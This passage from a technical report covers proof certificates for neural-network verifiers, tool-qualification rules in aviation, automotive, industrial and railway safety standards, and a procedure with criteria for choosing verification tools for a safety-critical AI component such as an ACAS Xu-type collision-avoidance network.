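| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
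| Text classification | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |

For the digit networks, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. After minimization, checking took about a sixth of the verification time. These times are averages over only the queries that every version solved, so they leave out the largest proofs. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of memory, at 16 GB, on 57 of 180 queries. With the first step alone, Marabou never ran out of memory and solved 151 queries instead of 123.

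The checking times come from Marabou's own checker, not the verified Imandra checker. Desmartin and colleagues describe an algorithm that also checks lemmas, but Isac and colleagues still listed support for lemma proofs in the Imandra checker as future work in November 2025. A team that wants to use the verified checker should first try it on a proof that contains lemmas.

The networks in the table are also small. The table includes every set of competition tasks on which the proof-writing version of Marabou ran reasonably well, and the largest network has 1,750 hidden neurons. Tools that don't write proofs can handle far larger networks, such as VGG16.

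### Certificates with exact fractions

Two papers from December 2025 propose a certificate format in which every multiplier is an exact fraction. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines one certificate for a contradiction and another for a derived bound, and proves that simple checkers for both are sound. It also proves that if a set of linear constraints on d variables has no solution, some subset of at most d + 1 of them has none either. A leaf's certificate can therefore stay short even if the verifier has added thousands of constraints.

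The companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), describes a verifier that would write these certificates and could also combine them. If one half of an input region has a certificate for y ≤ 0 and the other half has one for y ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1 holds in the whole region, and the verifier can reuse that bound elsewhere.

Both papers contain only theory and small examples worked by hand. The second gives its algorithms in pseudocode, releases no software, and proposes an evaluation but does not carry it out. It is therefore unknown how large the certificates would be for real networks, or how much they would slow down a verifier.

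One of the examples contains an error that an exact checker would catch. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU outputs, a1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.75) and a2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.75). The certificate should show that a1 + a2 can't reach 7/12, using these constraints:

- x1 ≤ 1
- x2 ≤ 1
- a1 − x1/4 ≤ 0
- a2 − x2/4 ≤ 0
- −a1 − a2 ≤ −7/12

The paper gives the multipliers 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which produce the sum −x1/4 − x2/4 ≤ −7/12. This still contains variables and is not a contradiction, so the paper's own checking algorithm would reject it. The multipliers 1/4, 1/4, 1, 1 and 1 work because they give the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12. The example's claim is true, and only its certificate is wrong.

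The example also shows a disadvantage of this format. Its checker requires all variables to cancel exactly, so a tiny rounding error in a multiplier makes the certificate invalid. A verifier that searches in floating point would have to convert its multipliers into suitable fractions first.

A reviewer should also check which bound a certificate proves. In the companion paper's main example, the safety property is y ≤ 1, but the certificate proves only the weaker property y < 1.1. The certificate format doesn't allow strict inequalities, so the certificate rules out y ≥ 1.1 instead of y > 1.

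### Why the fastest verifiers are harder to certify

The leading verifiers also use linear constraints, so many of their bounds could in principle come with Farkas vectors. For the small network, CROWN's bound y ≤ 3 is a sum of this kind, based on the lines a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1.

However, each line is valid only if its input, z1 or z2, lies between −2 and 2, and that range needs its own proof. In a deep network, every neuron has a lower and an upper bound that depend on the bounds in earlier layers. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 multipliers per bound, a complete record would contain 20 million numbers for a single branch. A verifier could save only the slopes it chose, such as the α values in α-CROWN, but the checker would then have to repeat the whole bound calculation.

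An exact checker can't use a GPU's fast floating-point arithmetic, and its fractions tend to get longer with every layer because each multiplication combines two numerators and two denominators. It can avoid this by rounding every bound outward, but then the rounding must also be proved sound.

Proof size and checking time also grow with the number of branches. Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves per query, for networks with only 300 ReLUs. GPU-based verifiers process many branches at once, so they could produce proof records faster than a computer can store or check them.

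Cutting planes need a different kind of evidence. In the small network, a1 + a2 ≤ 2 is a valid cut because no real input violates it. But CROWN's linear constraints allow a1 + a2 to reach 3, so no Farkas vector can derive the cut from them. Proving the cut would need case splits, as in the table for y ≤ 2.5, or a record of how the optimisation program found it.

Curved activation functions such as tanh are also harder to handle, because a Farkas vector can prove what follows from a linear upper bound on tanh but not that the bound itself is correct. Isac and colleagues list support for such bounds as a future goal and call it inherently more complex, because the proof has to justify each linear approximation. Max pooling and leaky ReLU are easier because they are piecewise linear, and the wine-type network that Isac and colleagues tested uses both.

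### Verified bound propagation

Instead of recording every step, researchers can prove once in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that a method for computing bounds is sound. A checker with such a proof can recompute the bounds itself. For ReLU, the central fact is that if z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The proof has two cases. If z ≤ 0, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is not negative. If z ≥ 0, multiplying both sides by u − l and rearranging gives l(z − u) ≥ 0, which is true because l is negative and z − u is not positive. Similar facts for weighted sums extend the result through all layers, so one theorem covers every network made of these parts.

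TorchLean, a framework for neural networks in Lean, follows this approach for interval and CROWN-style bounds. A tool such as α,β-CROWN could then find good slopes and splits without having to be trusted, because the verified checker would recompute the bounds. This approach removes the large records, but checking a large search would still be slow because the checker would need time for every branch.

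Another approach uses SMT solvers to check the rules that neural-network verifiers use. Avaljot Singh and colleagues published such a method in 2025. A proof about a rule applies to every network, but it doesn't rule out a programming error in a fast GPU implementation of that rule.

Proofs are still rare in practice. Isac and colleagues counted only a handful of attempts to make network verifiers produce them. VNN-COMP 2026 gave no points for proofs, and Marabou, which can produce them, did not take part. The results therefore don't show which of the 13 entrants could supply a checkable proof, so anyone choosing a tool has to ask each developer. A useful answer includes the proof format, the checker, and the options the user has to switch off.

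### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

A valid proof tree shows that the property holds for the network over the real numbers. Isac and colleagues point out that verifiers generally assume this ideal network and that modelling a particular implementation remains an open challenge. The network with the hidden term 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, from "The verified network and the deployed network", would pass even an exact, fully verified checker.

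A proof about the exact network can extend to the deployed one if it leaves a margin for rounding error. In the table for the small network, each largest value would stay negative for any limit above 2, so the same proof shows that the exact output never exceeds 2. If a separate analysis shows that rounding on the chip changes the output by less than 0.5, the deployed output also stays below 2.5. This analysis, which would also expose the hidden term, has to cover the chip's number format and order of additions. It becomes part of the trusted base unless it comes with its own proof.

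If engineers replace the weights with 8-bit integers, they need a new certificate. The checker can detect the change only if it compares the proof with the file they will install. Engineers could avoid a gap between the proof and the installed network by verifying the actual machine arithmetic with a bit-vector query, which can produce an LRAT proof, but this is realistic only for very small networks.

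## What safety standards require of verification tools

A proof checker checks whether one particular answer is right. Safety standards, many of which predate the proof formats described so far, mainly require evidence that a tool does its job reliably enough in a particular project. In aviation and the car industry, producing this evidence is called tool qualification.

### How standards decide what evidence a tool needs

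The evidence a standard requires for a tool depends on how much harm a tool error could do and whether another step would catch it. Unlike a faulty compiler, a faulty verifier can't put a bug into the product, but it can miss one that is already there. Engineers may still find that bug if they run all their tests anyway, but it may reach the customer if they dropped the tests because the verifier reported "proved".

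According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, aviation standards require a tool to be qualified if it automates, reduces or eliminates a process and its output isn't verified. Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* quotes a very similar clause from the car standard ISO 26262. So a tool may not need qualification if a separate program checks every answer it gives.

Qualification applies only to a specific use of a tool. MathWorks sells a kit of documents and test cases for its own tools, but its *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* states that the kit does not "prequalify" them. The user has to qualify each tool for each project and in the environment where it will run. All the standards Lawford compares also allow a team to qualify only some of a tool's features. When a vendor calls a tool "qualified", the buyer should therefore ask for which version,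 features and use.

### Aircraft

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It assigns software to a level according to the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor). Its companion DO-330 covers tools, and DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
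- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification, and the team uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool automates verification and could miss an error, but the team drops nothing else because of it.

The criterion and the software level together give the *tool qualification level* (TQL), where TQL-1 is the strictest:

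| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-5 has 14 objectives, according to figures Lawford cites from Nick Tudor of the company D-RisQ. The team must write down what it needs the tool to do, test that the tool does it, and record the exact version and its installation. TQL-4 adds another 24 objectives, most of them about detailed requirements for the tool itself, which research groups rarely write.

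*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of that name, identifies qualification under DO-330 as the most significant task remaining before the tool can support certification. It warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again. Wrong proofs about neural-network code reappeared in the 2025 version, which supports this caution.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, covers deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer et al., 2017) explains that before DO-333, a company that wanted to use formal methods as evidence had to justify them as an alternative method. Now it can claim credit for them directly, but it must justify that the method is sound and state the method's assumptions. Some tests on the real hardware are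 still necessary, because a proof about source code doesn't show that the code works on the target computer.

The organisers of a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, observed that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well. Evidence that a method is sound doesn't rule out errors in the program that implements it, such as the bug in ESBMC's k-induction, so a company needs both the soundness argument and tool qualification.

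### Cars, industrial systems and railways

Part 8 of ISO 26262 rates a tool on two scales. *Tool impact* is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1, TD2 or TD3, depending on whether confidence that someone or something will prevent or detect the malfunction is high, medium or lower. Together they give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

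| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

In ISO 26262, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more evidence, so the name is misleading. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the developers built the tool, validation by testing, and development according to a safety standard. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the product's safety level, which runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, it recommends the last two most strongly.

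Validation can be modest in practice. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying an existing tool with a set of tests. It argues that a subset of the possible test cases was enough because the aim was to show that the tool is accurate, not to cover every case. Such tests can catch gross errors and wrong settings, but they are unlikely to catch rare soundness bugs like those fuzzers found in mature SMT solvers.

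A test set finds more errors if it targets a known weakness. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) examines whether model checkers calculate numbers exactly as Simulink does. Engineers use Simulink to design control systems as block diagrams. The researchers built tiny artificial models, tried systematic combinations of features and used Simulink's results as the correct answers. Anyone relying on these tests must therefore trust Simulink's results, which is reasonable if engineers also generate the product's code from it.

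IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool has no output that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification and may miss a defect but can't create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the executable code. For T2 and T3 tools, the standard requires the project to assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, and then to take measures against those failures. For T3 tools, it also requires evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation.

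Verifiers belong in T2 whether or not their proofs replace tests, so Lawford maps both of DO-178C's criteria for verification tools to this class. The class alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the difference should appear in the assessment of reliance.

The railway standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and keeps the same three tool classes, T1 to T3. *Who watches the watchers* (2014) describes how the role of ProB, a checker for specifications in the B language, changed under the older standard. Engineers at first used ProB alongside formal proof. From 2009, Siemens used it instead of its earlier proof procedures to check the data of railway systems, so a bug in ProB that the provers might once have caught could now go unnoticed. ProB was still formally classed as T2, but its developers began a much larger validation effort and aimed to meet the standard for T3.

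### One verifier under two standards

Suppose a team uses a program verifier to prove that the braking monitor's code meets its requirements. The table classifies the verifier for a car at ASIL D and, for comparison, for aircraft software at level A.

| What the team does with the result | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the unit tests | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | Criterion 2, so TQL-4 |
| Drops only a manual code review and runs all unit tests | TI2 and probably TD2, so TCL2 | Criterion 3, so TQL-5 |
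| Has a trusted checker confirm every result | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 | No qualification for the verifier, but the checker needs it |

The first entry for DO-178C follows Lawford, who gives this case as his example of criterion 2. A company could argue that criterion 3 applies instead, because the proof and the unit tests serve the same objective and the tests are therefore not an "other" verification step. Because 24 objectives depend on which criterion applies, the company should settle this with the certification authority before the work starts.

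The last row holds only if the checker covers the whole path from the code to the result. If it checks only the SMT solver's answers, the team could argue that the solver needs no qualification, but could not argue the same for the program that translates the code into formulas.

Using two different verifiers is another option. Lawford points out that, read literally, both standards would require no qualification for either tool if each checks the other's output. In his example, a toolbox sends the same tables to the proof assistant PVS and the SMT solver CVC3. These two check each other, but the toolbox still needs qualification because it produces the input for both. Frédéric Pothon notes in a paper published by AdaCore that DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method but doesn't define how much credit the method earns, so certification authorities may differ in how they judge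 it.

A team that chose two neural network verifiers would also have to show that they are dissimilar. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN would be a poor pair because they compute bounds with the same library.

### What qualifying a solver or a model checker involves

Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver from France, is a rare example of a solver that went through the process. Airbus wanted to use it with Frama-C to verify C code for the A350 airliner. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, describes what Inria, the French computer-science institute, prepared for version 0.94:

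- a 65-page description of the qualified parts, with precise requirements for each
- about 600 tests of these requirements
- a version of the solver that disabled all unqualified features and recorded which requirements each run used

This took two to three person-months and has to be repeated for every future version. The work also let the developers review all their code and improve some of it. Alt-Ergo was an unusually easy case because it had only about 10,000 lines of code and a Coq proof for its core. The leading SMT solvers had 100,000 to 250,000 lines, and Tinelli considers the traditional process infeasible for them.

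NASA therefore paid for a study of both routes, qualifying the tool and qualifying only a checker. Wagner and colleagues at the aerospace company Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried it out from 2014 to 2016. Their NASA report, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, describes a simulated qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker that relies on SMT solvers. They produced a full set of qualification documents for Kind 2, with test cases that cover the features of its modelling language. They then showed that a team could instead have Kind 2 write a certificate for each result and qualify only the program that checks the certificates.

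The study showed that both routes are feasible. Code size is the best guide to their relative costs. The checker had 3,500 lines of C++, about a third of Alt-Ergo's size and a small fraction of the size of the solvers that Kind 2 calls.

Tinelli lists what a user of a model checker must trust before and after this change. The first list has nine items, including the checker's algorithms, their implementation, outside solvers and compilation. The second has five:

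1. the logic
2. the match between the model and the real system
3. the claim that a valid certificate really implies the property
4. the certificate checker
5. the reading of its input and output

Kind 2 also guards against translation errors by proving that its translation of a model behaves the same as the one produced by JKind, a separate tool developed by Rockwell Collins. The proof would not reveal a mistake that both translators make.

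Checking certificates was also slow in Tinelli's early tests, taking 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as the original verification for the three hardest models. Z3 did this checking, so the results still depended on a large solver. The talk's abstract, in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, calls it "not realistic" to move the whole burden to a simple checker, because making every part of a model checker produce proofs is complex and fully detailed certificates become too large. The proposed compromise is to formally verify some components and have the rest produce proofs.

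Although the project has ended, Kind 2 still writes proofs for a small separate checker, and Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* explains how to install the checker. A parallel study for NASA simulated qualification for another model checker, Java PathFinder, and for CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. The documents from both studies are public, so a company can use them as templates.

### Rules for proofs in Coq

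The most specific official rules for proof assistants come from computer security. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, and its highest levels call for formal models and proofs. ANSSI and Inria's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021) sets out what ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects when such a proof uses Coq, now called Rocq.

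The requirements cover four matters:

- **Version:** developers must account for the version of Coq they use. This matters because each version has its own list of known kernel bugs.
- **Features:** the document restricts which features of Coq a proof may use. Some options switch off checks that the kernel normally makes.
- **Axioms and hypotheses:** the rules treat these as part of what an evaluator has to assess.
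- **Rechecking:** the document covers the separate checker `coqchk`.

Rechecking with `coqchk` protects against tactics or plug-ins that tamper with the running program. It is less useful against a bug in the kernel's rules, because `coqchk` shares much of the kernel's code. To catch such a bug, an evaluator would need an independent checker, like nanoda for Lean.

*The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020) is mainly meant to make clear to developers and evaluators how ANSSI and Inria expect them to use Coq. Its rules are also meant to make formal developments easier to read and evaluate. Under DO-330, by contrast, most of the work goes into testing the tool. The focus on readability suits proof assistants because a kernel rarely accepts a false theorem by accident, but a reader can easily miss that a true theorem fails to express the intended security property.

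### Standards for AI components

None of the tool schemes above was written for neural networks. Under DO-178C, for example, engineers are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a single weight in a trained network. Several newer documents are meant to fill this gap.

**ISO/IEC 24029-2**, published in 2023, is the standard most relevant to neural network verifiers. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a network is robust, but doesn't require their use. It covers several techniques, including solvers and abstract interpretation. The user has to define the property and the range of inputs. The standard has no scheme for qualifying the verifier. It also sets no minimum size for the input range, so a company can follow it and still prove something too narrow to matter, such as robustness to changes of a single brightness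 level.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262. It requires a safety argument for the AI component, supported by evidence about its data, training and testing. Formal verification can be part of that evidence but is not compulsory. The standard also addresses confidence in the software tools engineers use to develop AI models, so a verifier whose results support the safety argument needs an assessment like the one in ISO 26262. It does not specify which soundness tests a network verifier must pass.

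**ISO/IEC TS 22440** is meant to give requirements for AI in safety functions in general. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which only offers guidance. TS 22440 was still in development in 2025, so a team should check its status before citing it in a safety argument.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published its machine-learning guidance as concept papers, which show what the agency expects to accept but are not binding. In April 2023, EASA and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace released *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report that looks for opportunities to use formal methods for machine learning and concentrates on neural networks.

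According to EASA, the report addresses the guidance's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. Network verifiers can help only with the trained model. They take its weights as fixed, so they can't check whether slightly different training data would have produced a very different network.

Cofer (2023), who also worked on the NASA study, describes formal methods as an "anticipated" means of compliance for several key objectives, meaning that a company may propose them but does not have to use them. The report's practical example is the network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components, which Collins also supplied to VNN-COMP.

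Cofer's slides also use "robustness" in a wider sense than is usual in network verification, to mean how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of the conditions it was designed for. Testing for this is much like the way avionics engineers test ordinary software with abnormal inputs. A proof that small changes to a normal image don't alter its label doesn't establish this kind of robustness, though verifying a rule that covers a whole region of sensor values, up to its edges, comes closer.

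Another EASA research project, MLEAP, examined data quality, generalisation to new inputs, and robustness. EASA lists three test cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu, and visual inspection for maintenance. Of these, network verifiers have a strong record only on ACAS Xu, whose networks take five inputs. EASA used the first findings in the second issue of its concept paper and expects the final report to support its rulemaking on AI.

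**ED-324**, also known as ARP6983, is the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists it as under development.

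The draft covers formal methods, and Cofer and Steve Beland of Boeing discuss their use in ED-324 in part of a video (EUROCAE, 2025). Until the final text appears, nobody can rely on the draft to settle how much credit a proof earns or what evidence the verifier needs. EUROCAE plans to follow the standard in June 2027 with supporting information and an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

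The position in the United States is no more settled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

### No publicly known qualified network verifier

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a qualified neural-network verifier. VNN-COMP's reports on the 2025 and 2026 entrants mention none, though a company may have qualified one in a confidential project.

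The lowest level under DO-330 looks achievable for a narrow use. A team could fix one version of a tool, allow only fully connected layers with ReLU, and specify the number format and every option. It would have to switch off methods that give only probabilistic results because, as Lawford notes, DO-178C does not apply to them. It would also need tests with known answers. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench could supply some, but together they have only 160 tasks in the 2026 competition, compared with about 600 tests for a small SMT solver. Finally, the team would have to include the GPU and its software libraries in the qualified set-up, because the order of additions can change the bounds.

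Qualifying a proof checker instead would avoid most of this. Imarabou, which checks Marabou's proofs, is the closest candidate because it uses exact arithmetic and parts of it have machine-checked proofs. It would first need to support the lemmas in Marabou's proofs. Even then, it could confirm only that a property holds for the network over the real numbers, so the safety argument would need separate evidence about rounding on the deployed chip.

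## Choosing tools for a safety-critical AI component

Since no neural network verifier is publicly known to be qualified, a team has to make its own case for the tools it uses. It should decide what it wants to prove before looking at tools, because teams that start with a tool tend to prove whatever that tool makes easy.

### A procedure

1. Write the property in plain words and as a formula, with the input range and the units. Try it on a few concrete inputs, including some that should violate it.
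2. Fix the artefact and its arithmetic. Record the exact network file, the number format, the processor and the order of additions. If the product will use 8-bit weights, convert the network now.
3. List the tool families that can express both the property and the artefact. Network verifiers suit a property of one run of the network, and model checkers suit a property of many control cycles.
4. Compare the tools in each family on evidence, using the criteria below.
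5. Run the best two or three on the actual files, and on test cases with known violations.

Doing everything in a proof assistant fails in practice, according to a set of slides by Daggitt (2026). This approach would mean writing the network as a function in Lean or Rocq, stating the property next to it and calling a network verifier as a tactic. Just writing down the network may crash the proof assistant, and someone would have to define the more than 3,500 types of operator in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Daggitt adds that even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only 13,000, so size is less of an obstacle for them.

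For step 5, teams can use the program that Ladner and colleagues have published for running VNN-COMP. It runs verifiers in a Docker container, an isolated software environment, on the user's own server. A team that puts its network and properties into the competition's format should be able to test most entrants under equal conditions.

### Criteria and the evidence for them

| Criterion | Question | Evidence | If the answer is poor |
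|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Does the tool accept the network and the property unchanged? | A run on the actual files | Rules the tool out, unless someone proves the changed network equivalent |
| Meaning of "unsat" | Is every "unsat" a proof? | The developers' statement for each mode | Rules the tool out if its output doesn't separate proofs from estimates |
| Trusted base | What must be correct, and who can inspect it? | A list of components, and the source code | A separate checker can offset it |
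| Documentation | What are the semantics, assumptions, supported operators and limits? | The manual and a public list of defects | Tests and written answers from the developers can offset it |
| Validation | How often is the tool wrong on cases like ours? | Tests with known answers, fuzzing, soundness benchmarks, competitions | A false "unsat" on a feature the team needs rules out that version |
| Checkable output | Can other people's software check each answer? | A format description, a list of covered features, a checker | A second tool can partly offset it |
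| Reproducibility | Can we repeat the run in five years? | An archived copy with all settings | Rules out a tool that changes without notice |
| Maintenance | Who will fix a bug next year? | Release history, number of developers, support contract | The team can maintain open code itself |
| Licence | May we use the tool, and everything it calls, for a product? | The licence texts | Rules the tool out |
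| Staff skill | Can our engineers write the specifications and understand a failure? | A trial by the people who will do the work | Training or outside experts can offset it |
| AI authorship | Did an AI system write the tool, and who reviewed the code? | Development history, and tests by other people | Checkable output can offset it |

An open-source verifier gives only partial access to the trusted base. Anyone can read α,β-CROWN's code, but it runs on PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA software, and for some tasks it calls Gurobi, which is closed source. PyRAT is itself closed source, so a customer would have to negotiate access to its code as well as a commercial licence.

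A long public list of defects is not a reason to reject a verifier. An empty list for a complex tool more likely means that few people have looked for bugs than that it has none. The first things to check are the reports of wrong "unsat" answers and which version fixed each bug.

Developers often tune their competition entries to the tasks, but König points out that practitioners usually run a verifier with its default settings. Most verifiers have dozens of settings. α,β-CROWN's developers publish their competition entry separately and recommend the main version for everything except reproducing the results. Its record of one wrong answer therefore comes from a version that a product team wouldn't install. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool competes without tuning, so its 94 wrong answers may be a better guide to ordinary use.

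A team can easily write its own soundness tests. In the small network from the first section, the input (0.9, 0.1) gives y = 1.8, so the claim y ≤ 1.79 is false, and a tool that reports it as proved is unsound. The team can do the same with any network by computing the output for one input and claiming a bound slightly below it. For a harder test, the team can set the bound just below the largest output found by a long search, so that only a tiny region of inputs violates the claim. These tests, like SoundnessBench, are meant to check the tool's proof procedure, so it helps to switch off its search for counterexamples.

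If a tool passes 300 such tests without a false "unsat", its error rate on similar cases is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests. Testing is therefore a good way to rule out bad tools, but it can't replace checkable output where a wrong answer could kill someone.

A checker is most convincing when people outside the verifier's development team wrote it. Omri Isac helped develop both Marabou's proof production and Imarabou, the checker with partly verified arithmetic, so the two programs could contain the same mistake. The machine-checked proofs about Imarabou reduce this risk for the arithmetic, but not for how the network file is interpreted.

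VNN-COMP 2026 is a good example to follow for reproducibility. The organisers replayed all counterexamples with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, and most teams named the exact version of their code. A product team should also record the graphics card, its driver and the time limit, since a slower computer may time out on a property that the original one proved. Some of the verifiers König tested don't return counterexamples by default, so the archived settings should turn on counterexample output.

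AI authorship matters most when the same agent wrote both the tool and its tests, because any misunderstanding would affect both. Vibecheck is the obvious example, but many programmers now use AI agents for part of their code, so teams should ask every tool's developers about their use of AI.

### What comparative studies found

The most systematic comparison comes from the railway industry. *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues, 2021) assessed 13 tools on 33 features. Eight researchers and railway engineers proposed the features in a workshop. Three of the researchers then installed the tools, read the manuals, ran small trials and challenged each other's ratings. Nine practitioners from one railway company then watched 15-minute demonstrations of seven tools and rated their usability from 0 to 100.

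| Tool | Usability | Links requirements to models | Railway products developed with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulink | 76 | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| ProB | 62 | No | Yes | Free |
| UPPAAL | 62 | No | None found | Depends on use |
| UMC | 57 | No | None found | Free |
| SPIN | 57 | No | None found | Free |
| Atelier B | 46 | No | Yes | Free |
| nuXmv | 37 | No | None found | Depends on use |

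The average usability score of 57 lies between "OK" and "good" on the questionnaire's scale. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that poor integration into a company's development process is a bigger obstacle than poor usability. Of the 13 tools, only Simulink could trace requirements and only Atelier B supported work in teams. None had a certificate under the European railway standards.

The practitioners only watched experts use the tools, so the scores reflect how well an engineer can follow a tool's work, not how easily one could learn it. The researchers also left out scalability and learning time because they couldn't judge either objectively. More importantly for a safety case, none of the 33 features concerns soundness, known defects or checkable proofs. The list is a good source of questions about process, but a buyer has to add questions about whether the tool's results can be trusted.

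*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) collected answers to 30 questions from 130 of 170 invited experts. While 92% said that formal methods can definitely make systems safer, only 19% said they definitely make development cheaper. The respondents have built careers on these methods, so their criticism is more informative than their praise. Two thirds agreed that researchers put too little effort into usable and robust tools. Many blamed the academic reward system, in which papers count for more than maintenance, and one wrote that there is "no business case for long term support of (academic) tools". Most neural network verifiers come from universities, so a team should expect to archive or maintain its own copy.

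Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who use program verifiers or proof assistants, and analysed 29 of the interviews. These are some of the difficulties they heard about:

| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| The work takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Slow proofs | 16 |
| Immature tools | 13 |
| Keeping proofs up to date when the code changes | 12 |
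| Having to change code because the tool lacked a language feature | 9 |
| Connecting verified code to unverified code | 8 |

The figures count interviewees who brought up a topic, so the true shares may be higher. More than half of the interviewees also help develop tools they use, so they may be more positive than other engineers. One of the missing language features was floating-point arithmetic, which neural network code almost always uses.

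The two studies seem to disagree about maturity, but they looked at different tools and different evidence. Ferrari and colleagues covered tools for system models and left out program verifiers. They rated 12 of their 13 tools as mature, based on release history, and call immaturity a "false barrier". Brugger and colleagues heard about daily work, such as error messages that don't show whether the code, the specification or the solver is at fault. A stable product can still be frustrating to use, which is why the criterion of staff skill calls for a trial.

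Staff skill also matters when language models write the code. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, adding an ordinary-language description to the formal specification did not significantly affect the models' success. A team may therefore be able to leave some code and proofs to a model, but its engineers still have to get the specification right.

Reports from ordinary engineers are rarer than surveys of experts. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) found no earlier paper that surveyed tools, applied them and gave advice on industrial use. Like the experts, it recommends making the tools more usable and automatic. FME, a European association for formal methods, keeps a list of surveys and evaluation reports for people choosing a method.

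For network verifiers, König's comparison is the most useful because it assumes the user has no inside knowledge. It also reanalysed the results of VNN-COMP 2022. On fully connected networks, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both performed well, but each solved many tasks that the other didn't.

### A worked selection

Suppose a drone uses a network of the ACAS Xu type, with 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the drone follows the one with the lowest score. C code runs the network, a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup, and there is a written argument that the whole system is safe enough.

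**The property.** In plain words, if the other aircraft is 1,000 to 3,000 metres away, ahead of the drone and flying towards it, the network must advise a turn. Let c be the score for "clear of conflict" and t1 to t4 the scores for the turns. The team requires at least one turn to score lower than c by 0.001 or more. The verifier then searches the input region for a violation:

t1 > c − 0.001,  t2 > c − 0.001,  t3 > c − 0.001,  t4 > c − 0.001

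With a margin of 0.001, rounding on the drone's processor can't flip the order of the two scores if it changes each by less than 0.0005. The margin also excludes ties, which the C code might resolve in favour of "clear of conflict". But trying the property on concrete cases shows a gap. A network that always turns towards the other aircraft would satisfy the property, so the team needs a second one about the direction of the turn.

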